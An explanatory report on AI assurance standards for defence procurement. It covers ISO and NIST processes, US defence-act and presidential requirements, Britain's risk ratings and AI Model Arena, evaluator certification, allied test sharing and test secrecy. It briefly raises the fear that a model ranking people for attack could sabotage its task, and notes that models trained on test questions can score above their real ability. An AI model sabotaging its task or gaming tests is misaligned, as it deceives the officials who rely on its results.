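The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national bodies such as the British Standards Institution. One of these bodies proposes a subject, experts from companies, governments and universities draft a standard, and the national bodies comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

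The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI, writes its own drafts and then invites comments. In January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, gave anyone 60 days to email suggestions. In one response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers shared their findings on how reliably AI agents work.

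Companies can ignore a standards body's documents until a law or contract requires them to comply. A clause in defence contracts made NIST's 110 security requirements for contractors' computers compulsory, with a deadline at the end of 2017. Contractors had to include the clause in their agreements with subcontractors that handled the protected information. But firms vouched for their own compliance, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that many had not met the requirements consistently. The Pentagon then designed a certification scheme, and the rule adding it to contracts took effect in November 2025, nearly eight years after the original deadline.

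Congress wants AI security to follow a similar path. Basumallik and colleagues explain that under section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must draw on NIST's publications to write security practices for AI. It must then amend its contract rules, or take a similar step, to make the practices binding on companies that develop or host AI for the department.

A contract for the ranking tool could likewise cite a test method, a pass mark and a list of organisations allowed to run the test. The supplier and the command might still argue about all three, but they would do so before either had a result to defend. Every bidder would face the same test. A supplier that thought its model unready could point to a failed test, which officials would find harder to dismiss as politics.

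Shared tests also save work. If checking the answers to a large test takes 2,500 hours, five agencies that each ran it on the same model would spend 12,500 hours. If they accepted one another's results, one agency could run the test for all of them. This works only if the agencies use the model for the same job, on similar material.

### Procedures, tests and products

Management standards cover how a company organises its work. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and correct problems. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, and Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025. The certificate could not show whether Anthropic's model, Claude, was fit to choose targets, because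 the auditors examined the company's procedures and not the model's performance on that task.

NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary standard still in draft, explains how to choose a benchmark (a standardised test for AI), run it and report the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together testing bodies from the EU and nine countries, including the US and the UK. In July 2026 it built on the NIST draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

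The network's guide covers some of the choices that the losing side would dispute. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, and score every model the same way. They may need to adapt the prompts to each model, since a prompt that suits Claude may make Gemini look worse than it is. If an AI model marks the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements. They should also keep the questions or answers private where they can, because a model trained on them may score higher than its ability warrants.

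But the guide covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out deliberate attempts to break a model, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and most of the problems specific to AI agents. It would therefore help the two sides agree on how to measure a tool that summarises messages, but would do little to ease Michael's fear of sabotage.

Product standards state what the product itself must do. In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7001, a product standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It grades a system from 0 to 5 on how well different groups, such as users and accident investigators, can find out what it did and why. A military buyer could specify a minimum grade for investigators and reject a drone that kept too few records. A similar standard for one use of a frontier model, such as identifying people in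 messages, is more realistic than one for the whole model, which has no single job.

### What the United States had produced by late 2026

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), NIST and CAISI joint work on assurance. The plan called for work to "refine" the Pentagon's frameworks for responsible and generative AI, as quoted by Pistillo and Stix. It also called for an intelligence community standard on AI assurance under ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which intelligence officials had signed that January. ODNI was still developing its AI policy framework and standards in March 2026, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

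The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the 2026 defence act, requires a framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and documentation of how developers built their models. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team that writes it. The level of assessment must depend on the risk of the use, so the same model could need much more testing for ranking people than for drafting emails.

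The framework must also include procedures for using assessments by other federal agencies. The Pentagon could therefore count CAISI's tests towards its own requirements, but the act does not require it to do the same for tests by METR or Britain's AISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes similar duties for the intelligence agencies, which must write testing standards for common uses and identify AI systems that one agency could reuse from another.

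The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) added tighter deadlines on 5 June. It gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to write a joint assurance strategy and submit standard test methods for national security AI. It also called for a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the policy to become contract requirements.

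| Work | Begun or ordered | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence community standard on AI assurance | July 2025 | No public version has appeared |
| Pentagon assessment framework | December 2025 | Due by 1 June 2027 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft in January 2026 | Allied testers were still citing the draft in July |
| Joint assurance strategy and standard test methods | June 2026 | Due on 3 October; no public version has appeared |
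| DualChem, a chemistry benchmark | Partnership began in February 2025 | Published in October 2026 |

The public work consists mostly of drafts and civilian tests, though some work may be classified. In August, NIST published a second draft of a framework for how organisations can build their own evaluations from several kinds of test, and it took comments until 6 October (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). In July, it opened a shared testbed that starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, 2026). The testbed uses data the models have not seen before, so they cannot rely on memorised answers. The Pentagon could copy that design for military tasks.

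The data and testing company Scale AI built DualChem with CAISI to measure how models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tested roughly 30 frontier models on its 600 questions, and that the best were about 67% accurate. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, which surprised Scale's research lead. These findings are useful, but this first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership began and covers only one field.

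The government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after adopting "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The officials may gain influence there, but a small testing body would lose experienced people while several of these documents were unfinished.

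### Britain's risk ratings and the AI Model Arena

Britain started with a rule for its own officials, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which treats rapid adoption and assurance as equally important. Officials rate each system's risk on a five-level scale, and the rating helps decide how senior its approver must be, according to Burges Salmon's *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*. A tool that forecasts demand for spare parts would presumably rate far below one that ranks people for attack.

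Testers have to check a system across the conditions it is designed for, at the edges of those conditions, and beyond them. For the ranking tool, that might mean ordinary messages in Arabic, then badly garbled ones, then messages in a language it wasn't designed to read. The ministry's Defence AI Centre supports this with an assurance framework that includes a risk assessment process, guidance on what to ask, and a model card, which is a standard form for describing an AI system.

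CSIS found two gaps. Each card describes a system in its own terms, so buyers have no common vocabulary for comparing rival products. The centre also has not published how much evidence is enough at each risk level, so a supplier can't tell whether 300 clean trials will satisfy an official or whether it should budget for 30,000. According to CETaS's study of the defence assurance market, unclear regulatory guidance is one factor limiting the supply of assurance, and confusion about what assurance firms offer is one factor limiting demand. Published minimum evidence requirements would help with both.

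Suppliers can produce evidence about their models on the centre's AI Model Arena. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes it as a pilot platform, developed with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, where suppliers demonstrate their models on defence tasks. Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement* reports that it can test up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

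In 2026 the Ministry of Defence used the Arena for a competition to find software that detects military objects in images. Its notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, said officials would judge how suppliers' models performed as well as their written proposals. The tender tracker Stotles listed the competition's value as £2.5 million and its closing date as 15 September. Judging performance gives a better chance to a small company that has a good model but no skilled bid writers.

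However, testing many models at once can overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose 100 models are all exactly 90% accurate and each has to classify 300 pictures. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The best of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner would score around 94% without being any better than the others. In practice the effect would be smaller, because models tend to fail on the same difficult pictures. The ministry can correct for it with little extra work by retesting the top few models on new pictures.

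CSIS wants the Arena to become permanent, with its own funding and the capacity to test at higher classification levels. The Arena's tests currently end before the purchase, and nobody has specified how officials should use the results afterwards. CSIS also wants a defined process for using them once a model is in service. For example, if a model detected 95% of vehicles in the Arena, that figure could go on its model card, and a fall to 85% in the field would trigger a new evaluation.

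### Certifying the people who test

In civilian government, DSIT has published a roadmap for trusted third-party assurance. It aims for professional certification, with an £11 million innovation fund to support the market and a £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. CSIS proposes counting civilian certification as prequalification for defence work, with further requirements to cover defence's operational, legal and security needs. An evaluator might have to show that its staff understand how officers verify a target.

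Standards bodies could certify the firms and people who test AI models, following the precedent of Cyber Essentials, a UK government certificate that companies must hold to win certain Ministry of Defence contracts. A company shows that it has five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates, and renews the certificate every year. The scheme works because nearly every company needs the same protections. A comparable certificate for AI models wouldn't work, because fitness for a task varies too much between uses. If evaluators were certified instead, a ministry buyer could choose one from a list and spend its time on the test itself.

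### Tests that allies would accept

NATO countries already accept one another's inspections of ordinary equipment. Under NATO Standardisation Agreement 4107, a government's inspectors can check work at a factory in their own country on behalf of an ally that is buying from it. With a similar rule for AI, Britain would not have to repeat a test that the Pentagon had just run on the same version of Claude.

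NATO's AI review board began work on a certification standard in 2023, and NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide approach to testing. Neither appears to have produced a public rule requiring allies to accept each other's AI tests. The international network's guide is the closest to a common method. NIST (2026) described a preliminary consensus among the network's members after they met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. But the network is civilian, only four of its nine member countries belong to NATO, and the guide does not oblige anyone to accept a result.

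Allies could begin by accepting each other's tests for unclassified tasks, such as translating technical manuals. Accepting tests for weapons would be much harder. An ally would need to see how the test worked, trust the people who ran it and have the same version of the model, which the American government can withhold. It might also set a stricter pass mark, so allies should exchange the counts of trials and failures as well as the verdict. With those counts, Britain could apply its own pass mark to the results of an American test.

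### Slow committees and fast models

ISO usually takes three years to develop a standard. A supplier that releases six versions a year would release 18 in that time, so a standard that named particular models or scores would be out of date before anyone could use it.

Test methods stay useful longer than test questions, which become less useful as models learn them. For example, the 3/n rule works for any model: if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Standards bodies can set such rules and leave the questions to a test facility that can replace them in weeks.

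For the parts that do change, CSIS recommends publishing provisional guidance and revising it with lessons from real purchases, as the Defence AI Centre is already doing with its assurance framework. If several bidders in an Arena competition interpreted "robustness" differently, the centre could clarify the term before the next one. This is quick, but the first bidders have to work with unclear rules while the ministry learns. The ministry should at least keep the rules fixed within each competition.

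Contracts must also specify which edition of a standard applies. If a contract cites a specific edition, the test may become obsolete, but if it cites the current edition, the government can change a supplier's duties by rewriting the standard. The Pentagon faced this problem in 2024, when NIST revised its security requirements for contractors, and officials had to tell firms to keep following the previous edition. A workable compromise is to adopt corrections to a test automatically and renegotiate any change in what the supplier must achieve. OpenAI's agreement raises a similar question about which version of the Pentagon's weapons policy applies.

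### Who writes the criteria, and who can read them

Large companies can dominate standards work without breaking any rule. Serving on a committee takes staff time for years, which Google can spare much more easily than a ten-person testing firm. Commenting on a NIST draft takes less time, but CAISI, NIST's AI centre, said it did not plan to publish the responses to its January draft, so outsiders can't easily tell whose suggestions it adopted. Publishing the responses would take little effort and would be the simplest improvement.

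The maker of a test can also have an interest in the results. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale told FedScoop that it could build more benchmarks "over and over again" for the government, so it hopes to sell more of this work. Neither fact shows that DualChem is biased, but CAISI should have someone unconnected with any developer check its questions and marking.

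Governments can distort standards too. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on, and one of its methods came from the NSA. Because the standard was public, two researchers at Microsoft were able to find a weakness in that method. They showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST dropped the method in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had kept such a secret.

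The NSA now plays a central part in testing AI, and much of that work is secret. The president's June memorandum directs the Pentagon to submit its test methods through the NSA's director. In August the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House completed a framework for the voluntary tests that month but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

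The government has good reasons to keep test questions secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test rather than the skill. Test questions for the ranking tool could also reveal whom the military is watching. But the government could still publish its method and classify only the questions and data, just as examiners routinely publish a syllabus and marking scheme while keeping the exam paper secret. If the pass mark must also be secret, the supplier's cleared staff should see it before the test.

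If a test is secret, a supplier that fails will not know whether its model performed badly or officials disliked its contract terms. The June memorandum makes this a practical worry. It requires AI systems to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards given objectives. It also tells agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Officials could use a secret test of steerability to remove a developer whose model refuses certain lawful tasks. If the test were published, they could still reject the model, but everyone would know which refusals had led to the company losing its contract.

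### Certificates and approval

In the 2000s the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone that regulators had never approved, and hid the silicone before inspectors arrived. A German inspection body had certified PIP's quality system. Surgeons and patients in many countries relied on the resulting European mark of conformity, and took a certificate about the company's procedures as a judgement on the implant.

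An officer could misread a mark from the Arena on the ranking tool just as they could misread a favourable test report. JSP 936 offers some protection, because a named official still has to approve the use at its own risk level. The software can also help by removing the mark from the officer's screen when the supplier installs a new version or the command adds a new language.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". Those means include the US national security test range, which still depends on money from Congress, and Britain's Arena, which CSIS says needs ring-fenced funding. The Ministry of Defence had more than 400 AI projects under way in April 2026, according to techUK. If officials require certificates for many of them before anyone has paid for enough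 testers, they will have to choose between long queues and superficial tests, and under a deadline they will probably choose superficial tests.
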